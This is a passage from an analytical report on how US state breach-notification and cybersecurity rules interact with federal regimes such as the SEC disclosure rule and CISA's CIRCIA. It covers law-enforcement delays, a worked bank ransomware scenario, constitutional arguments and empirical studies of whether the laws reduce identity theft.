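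The retailer can't decide for itself to delay the notice. A law-enforcement agency has to determine that the notice would "impede a criminal investigation", and an open investigation isn't enough by itself, according to Legal 500's *California Data Breach Notice Law Requires Consumer Alerts Within 30 Days* (2026). The statute doesn't require the agency to put its decision in writing, but the retailer would be wise to ask for a written decision in case the attorney general later questions the delay.

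While it waits, the retailer can prepare the letters and set up a telephone line. Once the FBI has seized the server and decided that notice would no longer compromise the investigation, the retailer has to send the letters promptly. Each letter must state whether a police investigation delayed it, if the retailer can determine that. Within 15 days of notifying customers, the retailer also sends a sample letter to the attorney general.

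California and New York set no limit on how long police can delay a notice. During the delay, thieves may already be selling customers' data, and customers who don't know about the breach have no reason to freeze their credit. California's disclosure requirement at least lets customers find out afterwards that police delayed the notice, while New York doesn't require the notice to mention the delay.

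Virginia's law gives police more grounds for delaying notice. A company that has contacted a law-enforcement agency may delay if the agency advises that notice "will impede a criminal or civil investigation, or homeland or national security". Virginia uses much the same wording in its separate breach laws for insurers and medical information.

The difference could matter if a foreign intelligence service broke into a company and American agencies wanted to watch what it did next. The FBI could tell a Virginia company that notice would harm national security, even if nobody expected to make an arrest. In California or New York, the FBI would have to conclude that notice would impede a criminal investigation. It usually could, because breaking into a computer is a crime whoever does it, so the practical gap is probably narrow. The gap would be widest in an intelligence operation with no criminal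 case.

Virginia still gives the decision to a law-enforcement agency. The NSA might know why secrecy matters, but it doesn't investigate crimes, so it would presumably have to persuade the FBI to make the request. This arrangement is sensible because the company deals with an agency it can identify and call, and the state doesn't have to see the intelligence behind the request or judge whether it is sound.

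Virginia's fraud requirement also affects notice of breaches by spies. Spies who steal personnel files may want to recruit or blackmail the people in them rather than open credit cards in their names. A company that knew this might owe no notice under Virginia's general law, but companies rarely know in the first weeks who broke in. Equifax warned people about identity theft in 2017, and the Justice Department did not charge four members of the Chinese military with the breach until 2020.

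### The SEC's narrower delay

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its own disclosure rule in July 2023. A listed company must publish a notice within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule is meant to inform investors, so a ransomware attack that closes a factory can require disclosure even if no personal data leaks.

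Only the United States Attorney General can delay this notice on security grounds. He or she must determine that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tell the SEC so in writing. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. Any longer delay requires an SEC order.

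A company that wants to delay disclosure normally asks the FBI, which passes the request to the Justice Department. In 2024, hackers copied call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T disclosed the theft in July. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, which could be valuable to a foreign spy. But they contained no customer names or Social Security numbers, so most state breach laws probably didn't require a notice.

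The SEC's exception is much harder to use than the states'. A county sheriff can delay a breach letter indefinitely under California law but would have to persuade the U.S. Attorney General to delay an SEC filing at all. A listed company that wants to keep a breach quiet may need both kinds of delay, because permission under one rule doesn't apply to the other. The FBI can coordinate the two, since it handles requests to the Justice Department and also counts as a law-enforcement agency under state law.

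The SEC rule may not last. Two Republican-appointed commissioners voted against it, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025), and Republicans now have the majority. Breyer's *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025) reports that five banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the incident-disclosure requirement. One of their complaints was that the provision for delaying disclosure is too narrow and complicated to protect an investigation. Free Writings, a securities-law blog, reports that in April 2026 the groups asked the SEC to repeal or substantially narrow both the incident rule and the annual disclosures about cybersecurity management.

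The banks have a reasonable point that criminals can exploit public disclosure. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack. The SEC's disclosure rule wasn't yet in force, but the gang clearly saw it as a way to pressure victims.

The incident rule still appears to be in force in late 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, describes an SEC review of most non-financial disclosure requirements and many proposals to cut them back, but none of the proposals it describes would repeal the incident rule.

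### Why Congress never replaced the state laws

Members of Congress have introduced breach-notification bills since 2003. The states responded most clearly to the Data Acquisition and Technology Accountability and Security Act, which two House members circulated in 2018, after the Equifax breach. The bill would have preempted state laws requiring companies to notify consumers and attorneys general.

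Businesses had good reasons to want a single rule. Suppose an intruder opens an employer's file of names and medical notes but doesn't copy it. The employer would have to notify its New York staff. It probably wouldn't have to notify those in California, where notice is required only if data is acquired, or those in Virginia, whose general breach law doesn't cover medical notes. It would have to work this out for every state where its staff live, while its engineers were still trying to get the intruder out. A uniform rule would give all the staff the same protection and cost less to follow.

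The laws also keep changing. A rewritten Oklahoma statute took effect in January 2026, adding a duty to notify a regulator and some protection from liability for companies with good security, according to Inside Privacy's *Oklahoma substantially amends its data breach notification statute*. Delaware tightened its law in September, with immediate effect, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates*. A company can simplify compliance by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but then that state's legislators in effect decide what people in the other forty-nine receive. Some critics think these differences between state laws are both expensive and unconstitutional.

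In March 2018 the attorneys general of 32 states wrote to oppose the bill. They objected that it would cover only breaches affecting at least 5,000 consumers, leaving smaller regional ones unreported, and would let companies decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. PubKGroup's *Attorneys General Stress Need for State Data Breach Laws* reports that they also expected to lose valuable information and opportunities for enforcement. They saw a role for both state and federal agencies.

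The attorneys general were defending their own powers, but their objection to the 5,000-person threshold is strong. A breach at a clinic with 3,000 patients is unlikely to attract a federal agency's attention, and those patients are as exposed as the people affected by the Equifax breach. The attorneys general's complaint about relying on companies' judgment is weaker, because Virginia and many other states already let companies decide whether harm is likely. The bill could have answered part of that complaint by requiring companies to give the attorney general a written explanation, as New York does.

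A federal floor was the obvious compromise, but it would have given businesses little of what they wanted, because they would still have had to check every state's law as well as the federal one. They therefore pressed for a ceiling, which the attorneys general would not accept.

Businesses also disagreed. Banks wanted retailers to meet security standards similar to the ones banks already faced, and retailers objected to bills that would exempt banks from the new notification duties. A narrower bill covering financial firms passed a House committee in September 2018 but did not advance further.

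By then Congress had less reason to act. Alabama and South Dakota had enacted their laws in March 2018, the same month as the attorneys general's letter, so every state now had one. Ten years earlier, a federal law would have given some Americans a right to notice that they didn't have. After March 2018 it would mainly have made the rules uniform, and it could have reduced protection for people in the states with the strictest laws. Strong evidence that the notices greatly reduced identity theft might have made the details seem more urgent to legislators, but there was none.

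Replacing the state laws wouldn't have given companies a single rule. Perkins Coie's *2025 breach notification law update* (2025) finds that federal agencies' own requirements are wide-ranging and take different approaches. A publicly traded hospital company, for example, would still have had to comply with both HIPAA and SEC rules, which set different triggers and deadlines.

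## How does CISA fit with state reporting rules, and what does the overlap cost?

CISA is about to add a mandatory report to the notices that companies already send to state and federal agencies. Until now it has relied mostly on advice and voluntary cooperation. A hospital that found an intruder in its network could ask CISA for help, but it usually didn't have to report the intrusion. Many victims had good reason not to, because news of a breach attracts lawsuits and frightens customers.

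SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the federal reporting requirement to attacks such as the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. Congress passed CIRCIA the next year. State breach-notification laws couldn't have given federal officials the information they wanted, because those laws cover stolen personal data, and an attack can stop a pipeline without exposing any.

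Other federal bodies already require some companies to report cyber incidents to CISA. These include operators of pipelines, railways, airports and parts of the electricity grid, according to CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). CIRCIA would extend the duty to most large companies in sixteen sectors.

### What CIRCIA will require

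Under the U.S. Code, a covered company must report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to require an incident report.

The incident report describes the affected systems, the flaw the attacker exploited, the defences in place and the effect on the company's operations. A ransom report gives the amount paid and the payment instructions, such as a virtual-currency address, which may help investigators link victims of the same gang. The company has to send updates until it has dealt with the incident.

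If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for the information and then issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue to enforce it.

The 2024 proposal covers any organisation in the sixteen sectors that is too large to count as a small business, along with smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. CISA estimated that it would cover 316,244 organisations. Because food and agriculture is one of the sectors, a large restaurant chain might have to report in the same way as a power company.

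Many participants in CISA's June 2026 public meetings on the proposal wanted the agency to drop the size test, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). Several also warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. Others worried that collecting descriptions of so many companies' unrepaired flaws in one place would create a target for foreign intelligence services. CISA asked for specific alternative wording but didn't commit to narrowing the rule.

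None of these duties is in force yet. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. CISA also missed its September target, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Such reviews can take 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final version may cover fewer companies, but CISA can't change the 72-hour and 24-hour limits because Congress wrote them into the Act.

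### Can a report to a state replace a report to CISA?

A company may skip the CISA report if it already has to give "substantially similar information to another Federal agency" within a similar time, and if CISA has an agreement with that agency to share reports. DFS is not a federal agency, so a report to DFS can't replace one to CISA, even if both require identical information. CISA can't fix this in its final rule because Congress would have to amend the Act.

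The exception may not help many companies with federal reports either. Fein and colleagues point out that the proposal named no existing federal rule that would qualify. The banking agencies require notice within 36 hours, which is before CISA's deadline, but they prescribe no particular content. A bank can comply with a short email or a phone call, which would probably give CISA too little information for the exception to apply.

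States could remove some of the duplication themselves. New York, for example, could add a federal equivalence clause to Part 500, so that a bank that reported to CISA would not have to report separately to DFS. CIRCIA requires CISA to pass reports to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours but has no similar requirement for states, so DFS would have to reach its own arrangement with CISA or ask the bank for a copy.

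### What a state may do with a CISA report

CIRCIA probably does not displace state reporting rules. Nothing in the Act expressly preempts them, and a company can report to both governments. The Act also lets CISA reports inform new regulations under "Federal or State regulatory authority", so Congress evidently expected states to go on regulating cybersecurity. A company might argue that Congress meant to displace state rules because the Act's savings clause protects only the powers of federal officers and agencies, but that argument is weak.

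The Act does restrict how states use the reports. Under the U.S. Code, a state may not regulate or penalise a company using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency". State open-records laws don't apply to the reports, and no one can use them as evidence in a state court or before a state regulator.

Suppose a bank tells CISA that it delayed fixing the flaw that let the attackers in. If DFS learns this only from the CISA report, it can't fine the bank for the delay. But if DFS examiners find the same fact in the bank's repair records, they can act on it, because the Act protects the report but not the bank's ordinary records.

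This is a sensible compromise. The bank can be candid with CISA without giving its regulator an admission to use against it, but telling CISA about a failing doesn't stop the regulator from finding out another way. The protection is less useful to a company that must also report to other regulators. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* singles out companies with duties to the SEC, DFS or the Defense Department, since much of what they tell CISA will also reach another agency directly.

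The only exception to the restriction on regulatory use is for a government body that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA. If New York let banks do this, a bank would file one less report but lose some protection against DFS using its CISA report for regulation, so it might reasonably prefer to file both.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has similar terms for voluntary sharing. It lets companies exchange technical warnings with one another and with government, such as the internet address an attacker is using, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. State open-records laws don't apply to these warnings, and state regulators can't use them to punish the company that shared them. Unlike CIRCIA, the 2015 Act also expressly preempts state laws that restrict the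 sharing it authorises.

That Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. *NCD Cairncross prioritizes reauthorizing CISA 2015, streamlining regulations* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity policy, was lobbying for its renewal. Congress let it lapse, then revived it that November. The most recent extension ran only through September 2026, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. Unless Congress has renewed it since, a company that warns a competitor about an attack today does so without the Act's protection. CIRCIA wouldn't replace that protection, because it covers reports to CISA, not warnings between companies.

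### A ransomware attack on a New York bank

Suppose a New York-chartered bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System and the CIRCIA rule is in force as proposed. The bank has a publicly traded parent company and customers in New York, California and Virginia.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the bank concludes that ransomware has disabled its payment systems and that the incident is serious enough to report. It pays the ransom at noon on Wednesday. On Thursday the parent decides that investors would consider the attack important. On Monday 8 March, the bank discovers that the attackers also copied customers' names and Social Security numbers.

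| Who gets the notice | What starts the clock | Deadline | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal Reserve** | Bank determines that the attack has seriously disrupted its operations | Tuesday 2 March, 9 p.m. (36 hours) | Partly duplicates the DFS and CISA reports |
| **DFS: incident** | Bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Duplicates the CISA report |
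| **CISA: incident** | Bank reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Duplicates the DFS report |
| **DFS: ransom** | Bank pays | Thursday 4 March, noon (24 hours) | Duplicates the CISA ransom report |
| **CISA: ransom** | Bank pays | Thursday 4 March, noon (24 hours) | Duplicates the DFS notice; bank can combine it with its CISA incident report |
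| **SEC and the public** | Parent determines that the attack is material | Wednesday 10 March (four business days) | Different purpose; could conflict with a secret investigation |
| **DFS: reasons for paying** | Bank pays | Friday 2 April (30 days) | No federal equivalent among these notices |
| **Customers in New York and California** | Bank discovers the data theft | Wednesday 7 April (30 days) | One letter can meet both laws |
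| **Customers in Virginia** | Bank reasonably believes that the theft will lead to fraud | Without unreasonable delay | The same letter can serve |
| **New York attorney general, Department of State and State Police** | Bank has to notify New Yorkers | When the letters go out | Repeats much of what DFS already knows |
| **California attorney general** | Bank notifies more than 500 Californians | Thursday 22 April, if the letters go out on 7 April (15 days) | A copy of the customer letter |

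The worst duplication comes in the first three days, when the bank describes the same attack to the Federal Reserve, DFS and CISA. Two of those three are federal, so the bank would still have to describe the attack twice if the DFS notice were abolished. The bank also knows least about the attack then. If it tells DFS on Thursday that the attackers took no customer data and discovers the following Monday that they did, its lawyers have to correct the record with each agency.

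The bank can combine its customer notices by writing one letter that meets the strictest requirements and sending it to everyone. It still has to work out which state each customer lives in and which officials to tell.

The bank can comply with all of these duties without breaking any law. The closest it would come to a conflict is if the FBI asked it to keep the attack quiet while agents traced the gang. The FBI could delay the customer letters on its own authority, but only the United States Attorney General could delay the SEC filing. If the Attorney General refused, the parent would have to disclose the attack publicly on 10 March, even if the agents objected. Preempting every state law would not resolve this conflict, because it is between two federal policies.

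### How much of the overlap is federal

The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 report to Congress, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. All fifty states also have breach-notification laws, but a company deals only with the laws of the states where its affected customers live.

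Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made a wider count that included rules on matters such as security plans. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, 80 of which had reporting requirements that might duplicate others. GAO called the duplication "potential" because two rules can require the same kind of report but apply to different companies. Fifteen financial-sector regulations already require the kind of incident reports that CIRCIA would require.

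Nobody in government is clearly responsible for the overlap between state and federal rules. CIRCIA set up a Cyber Incident Reporting Council to coordinate federal requirements, but not state ones. Participants in the June meetings asked CISA to align its rule with state rules, HIPAA and the SEC's rule. Fein and colleagues report that CISA promised to coordinate with "relevant partners" but didn't say it would loosen the test for a substitute report.

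The White House has been more optimistic. In March 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to make sure incident reporting was "not overly burdensome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that he said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements. He may be right about the federal rules if CISA has signed sharing agreements with other agencies. For state rules, CISA can at most ask similar questions so that companies can reuse their answers.

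CISA estimated that its proposal would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033. Companies would pay $1.4 billion of that, or about $4,400 for each covered organisation over the whole period. The largest part is the initial cost of reading and understanding the rule, which even a company that never suffers an attack would pay.

These figures measure the cost of CIRCIA and give little indication of what state rules add. GAO counted regulations, not the hours companies spend on them. The most important burden is probably the time reporting takes from the few people who understand an attack while it is happening. An average across 316,000 organisations obscures that burden, because most of them won't have a serious incident in a given year. Identical questions and a single online form would save much of that time without repealing any state's law.

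### CISA's shrinking staff

CISA would have to read all these reports with fewer people than it had when it proposed the rule. About 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. By the end of 2025, the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce. In its 2026 budget, the administration proposed cutting the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649.

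CISA has since hired more than 200 people for its most important roles and expects more than 400 others in the coming months. But about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearances in September, and new staff will need time to build up the experience of the senior officials who left. CISA's estimate implies more than 19,000 CIRCIA reports a year once companies start filing, and a report helps other companies only after someone has analysed it and sent out a warning.

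States have also lost federal help. CISA largely stopped supporting state and local election officials and ended its funding for outside election-security programmes. In March 2025 it cut about $10 million a year from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that runs the main threat-sharing network for state and local governments. That September it let its remaining agreement with the centre end, and the network now charges its members.

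These cuts weaken the argument that states should leave security to better-resourced federal agencies, since those resources depend on each administration's priorities. But the cuts don't show that states can take over the work, since DFS still has no foreign intelligence of its own. Cairncross himself has said that dividing duties between federal, state and local governments leaves gaps that foreign adversaries can exploit, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Cyber Director Seeks Corporate Help on Network Defense* (2025). Cutting the federal support that used to connect these governments presumably widens those gaps.

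### Are divergent state laws unconstitutional?

Kosseff argues in *Hamiltonian Cybersecurity* (2018) that states are the wrong level of government to regulate cybersecurity. Attackers ignore state borders and companies run national networks, so he sees little sense in fifty separate sets of rules. He also considers the existing state laws inadequate, which the bank example partly supports. If the thieves had copied no data, the three states' breach laws would have required no notice, even though the bank's customers couldn't make payments.

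He argues that some of these laws may violate the dormant Commerce Clause because complying with so many of them burdens interstate trade more than it benefits each state's residents. The strictest state can also end up setting the rules for companies elsewhere.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument much harder to win. The pork producers said California's law would force farmers in other states to rebuild their barns, and they asked the Supreme Court to treat laws with such out-of-state effects as almost automatically invalid. All nine justices refused. Many state laws affect behaviour elsewhere, and the Court saw no rule against that as long as the state wasn't favouring its own businesses. Breach-notification laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike.

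Kosseff's claim about excessive burdens is still viable, but barely. Three justices thought judges should not weigh economic costs against moral benefits, as the pork case would have required. But six still accepted that courts could strike down a neutral law whose burden on trade clearly outweighs its benefits, and four of those six would have let the producers try to prove it. A company challenging a breach law might do better than the pork producers, because the costs and benefits of such a law both involve money and practical harm. The company would need evidence of what the law costs and how little it helps, and the inconvenience of reading fifty different laws would not be enough.

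Long before *Ross*, Goldsmith and Sykes (2001) defended state regulation against the worry about inconsistency in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*. They argued that companies often face different rules in different states, and that this alone doesn't make the rules unconstitutional. The important question is whether a company can comply with all of them at a reasonable cost. It usually can with breach notices, by sending Californians one letter and Virginians another.

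The Supreme Court has struck down state laws that conflicted with other states' laws. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers had to change them when going from one state to the other. Security rules could create a similar problem, since a company can't easily run a separate network for each state. If one state required companies to keep access logs for three years and another required them to delete the same logs after one year, a company with a single set of logs would have a strong legal case. Most state security rules, however, set minimum standards, so a company can satisfy them all by meeting the highest.

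Congress can also permit state rules that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. It did so in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves insurance regulation largely to the states, so an insurer would struggle to use the doctrine against Part 500. Banks and lenders have a slightly better argument, because the savings clause in Gramm-Leach-Bliley only limits that Act's own preemptive effect, and courts want a clear statement before they read a statute as allowing states to burden interstate trade.

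Kosseff's argument for a national law is stronger than his argument that the state laws are invalid. Congress could reasonably decide that the existing laws cost too much to follow, even if all of them are constitutional.

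## Do state cybersecurity rules improve security?

Whether the state laws cost too much depends partly on what they achieve. Almost all the research on their effects concerns breach-notification laws, and most of it measures identity theft. These laws could reduce identity theft because people who are told of a breach can protect themselves, and because companies may spend more on security to avoid having to notify people. Only better security at the companies would make computers harder to break into.

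### Identity theft after the notification laws

The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). Identity theft was already rising, so comparing its rate before and after each law would not have isolated the law's effect. Identity theft complaints to the FTC rose from about 54 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 84 in 2005.

Instead they relied on differences in when states adopted their laws. Eight states followed California in 2005 and nineteen in 2006, and five had no law at the end of 2009. Ohio, for example, had a law from 2006 and Kentucky had none. If complaints had then grown by 10% in Kentucky but 4% in Ohio, this method would have attributed the difference to Ohio's law.

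Romanosky and colleagues made this comparison across all fifty states, using complaints from 2002 to 2009. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit. In the published version, they estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The true effect could be much smaller. A manuscript version estimates a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. An early version, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the security expert Bruce Schneier put the average fall in that version at 2%.

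It is also unclear how much breach-related identity theft the laws prevented. The researchers couldn't separate thefts that began with a breach from those that began with, say, a stolen wallet, so the 6% is a drop in all reported identity theft. If breaches caused a third of it, the laws would have had to prevent nearly a fifth of breach-related thefts. That seems like a lot for letters that many people ignored. The paper cites a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices, and fewer than one in ten of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

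Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that the states with the worst identity theft passed laws sooner. This helps rule out the possibility that a later fall in identity theft was only a return to normal levels.

The benefit may not have lasted. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found a fall in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the full period from 2005 to 2019. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), which used data up to 2017, found that the laws still slightly reduced identity theft. People may have stopped paying attention to breach notification letters as more arrived. Any benefit also became harder to detect once almost every state had a law, because few states remained for comparison.

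### Which provisions seem to help

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that researchers have treated very different laws as if they were the same. He also used FTC complaints, but he estimated the effect of each provision separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the state's identity-theft rates before adoption. He estimated the effect as the difference between the two after adoption.

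| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| State's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Company must notify the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Law covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Company must give notice even if it thinks the risk is low | About +5% |

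Adding these figures together would be a mistake because a legislature may adopt several provisions in one bill. Still, notifying officials seems to help. Kesari can't show exactly why, but suggests that regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than an ordinary consumer. This finding supports New York's practice of requiring notice to state officials even when a federal rule already covers notice to customers.

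The increase in the last row could mean that people who receive letters about harmless incidents learn to ignore serious ones. The letters might also prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, in which case the law would be increasing reports of theft rather than theft itself. Complaint data can't distinguish between these explanations. Romanosky and colleagues had the same concern about their own study, but their result held when they adjusted for how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft.

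Kesari (2022), in *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?*, estimated that California's 2016 notification standards reduced reports of medical identity theft by 3.5 per 100,000 people.

Researchers disagree about what this work means for Congress. Vaaler and Greenwood want a national notification law, with an expert body to set technical standards and publish information about breaches. Kesari wants any federal law to set a floor that states can exceed, because states came up with the provisions that seem to work best. Kesari has the better argument on preemption. If the state laws have failed, a federal copy would probably fail too, and a federal floor could include the expert body that Vaaler and Greenwood want.

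### Do companies improve their defences?

Supporters of notification laws expect companies to invest in security because customers will abandon careless ones. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, a hardware chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. The study compared debit-card sales at 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with sales at 114 stores that did not. If customers were punishing Home Depot, sales at the stores near a Lowe's, where switching was easy, should have fallen relative to sales at the others, but the study found no evidence that they did.

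They suggest that notification laws may therefore be ineffective, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%, although their figures for customer visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. A company may also improve its security to avoid lawsuits and the cost of sending notification letters, even if its customers would stay after a breach.

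Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, also used the fact that states adopted the laws at different times, but their results are more encouraging. They found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after a law took effect. Firms under these laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Breaches fell more among firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data, as one would expect if the laws caused the fall.

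Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in the number of breaches or exposed records. They used breaches that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit, recorded from 2005 to 2019. The result was the same for different kinds of firm, breach and law. Kim and colleagues followed individual firms, while Vaaler and Greenwood compared states, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Rules that require a security programme

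Breach-notification laws mainly govern what a company does after a break-in, while Part 500 also requires it to prepare for one. David Thaw compared these approaches in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), using interviews with companies' security chiefs and data on reported breaches. Some of the organisations he studied had only notification duties. Others, such as hospitals and banks, also had to run security programmes under federal law. He concluded that combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone.

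This is only indirect support for New York's decision to require both, because the programme duties Thaw studied were federal and his work came before Part 500. Hospitals and banks also differ from other organisations in the data they hold, the money they can spend and the criminals they attract, any of which could affect how often they have breaches.

No published study appears to compare breaches at firms covered by Part 500 with breaches at similar firms that aren't, and none appears to do so for the insurance commissioners' model law. DFS's settlements show what some firms were doing wrong when attackers got in, but not how many attacks Part 500 has prevented.

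It looks feasible to study whether these rules improve security. A researcher could compare insurers in states that adopted the insurance model law at different times. For Part 500, they could compare firms just above and below the staff limit for the small-firm exemption. An insurance agency with 19 staff doesn't need an annual penetration test, whereas one with 21 does unless its revenue or assets are low enough for an exemption. Both have to report incidents to DFS, so the department already holds much of the information needed to see whether the extra duties help. Serious incidents at small firms may be too rare to give a clear answer, but it would be worth checking.

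### Why the effect is hard to measure

A reporting rule increases the number of known incidents even if security is improving. Suppose a state's companies suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 20. After the state passes a notification law, they suffer 80 and disclose 60. The published count has tripled although the number of breaches has fallen by a fifth. Romanosky and colleagues chose to study identity theft partly for this reason. Security could also have improved in the period Vaaler and Greenwood studied, even though they found no change in the count. The fall that Kim and colleagues found is stronger evidence of improvement, because better reporting should have pushed their numbers up.

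State laws also affect people in other states, as California's did after the ChoicePoint breach. If a retailer in Alabama encrypted all its files to avoid notifying its Californian customers, its Alabama customers benefited too, even before Alabama had a notification law of its own. A researcher who compared the two states would count those Alabama customers as unprotected and underestimate the effect of California's law. Part 500 raises the same problem, since an insurer that secures its network to comply with it protects customers in every state.

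Attackers change their methods as well. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which security spending reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones, possibly because skilled hackers inferred from the spending where to look. Criminals can also switch from selling stolen identities to demanding ransoms, so identity theft could fall without companies becoming any safer.

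A law's existence is also weak evidence of how well officials enforce it. The Century Foundation, a think tank, published a report in about 2018 by an author who had worked on both federal and state investigations. In the author's experience, joint investigations by several states moved at a third to half the pace of comparable federal ones. The attorneys general leading them usually had no technologist and sometimes had to rely on federal experts. A study that compares states with and without a law groups states that enforce it vigorously with states that rarely enforce it.

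### Protection from thieves and from spies

Even a large, lasting fall in identity theft would show better consumer protection but would be weak evidence that companies had become better at keeping out foreign intelligence services. If spies keep stolen records for their own use, the FTC gets no complaints. Identity theft data could therefore change very little after a theft like the Equifax breach, which exposed the data of about 147 million people and which American prosecutors blame on the Chinese military.

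*Defining Cybersecurity Law* (Kosseff 2018) makes a related criticism, that American cybersecurity law, including the state notification laws, concentrates on personal information and neglects the systems and secrets that matter most to national security. Its main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government attributed to North Korea. The attackers stole employees' personal data, but they also wiped about half of the company's computers and servers. They threatened violence at screenings of *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and Sony cancelled the film's initial cinema release. The state notification laws dealt only with the theft of the employees' data.

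This criticism is weaker against Part 500, whose duties to test systems and report ransomware apply even if no personal data leaks. Some of its controls should also hinder spies. Multi-factor authentication, for example, makes a stolen password less useful to any attacker, although a well-funded intelligence service can break in by other means.

But Part 500 wouldn't have applied to Sony's film studio, and it doesn't cover power companies or defence contractors. The Century Foundation's report proposed that states extend security requirements to critical infrastructure through the agencies that already regulate each sector, and through conditions in state contracts. That would cover more of the systems Kosseff worries about, but none of these studies measured whether the requirements could stop a government-backed attacker.

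State and federal cybersecurity rules have operated side by side for more than twenty years, which is good evidence that they can coexist. There is much less evidence that state rules make companies more secure, and it depends heavily on a study by Kim and colleagues. Vaaler and Greenwood contradict that study's main finding.

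## What has happened when state regulators and national-security agencies collided?

State and federal cybersecurity rules have coexisted partly because state officials regulate companies while the security agencies go after attackers. But their work has sometimes conflicted. State officials questioned telephone companies about secret work for the NSA, New Jersey wanted tougher security at chemical plants than the Department of Homeland Security did, and New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) punished a bank for hiding Iranian payments while federal agencies were still investigating it.

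### The NSA's telephone records

In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that large telephone companies had been giving the NSA records of who called whom. Officials in five states began using their ordinary powers over utilities and consumer protection to ask the companies whether this was true.

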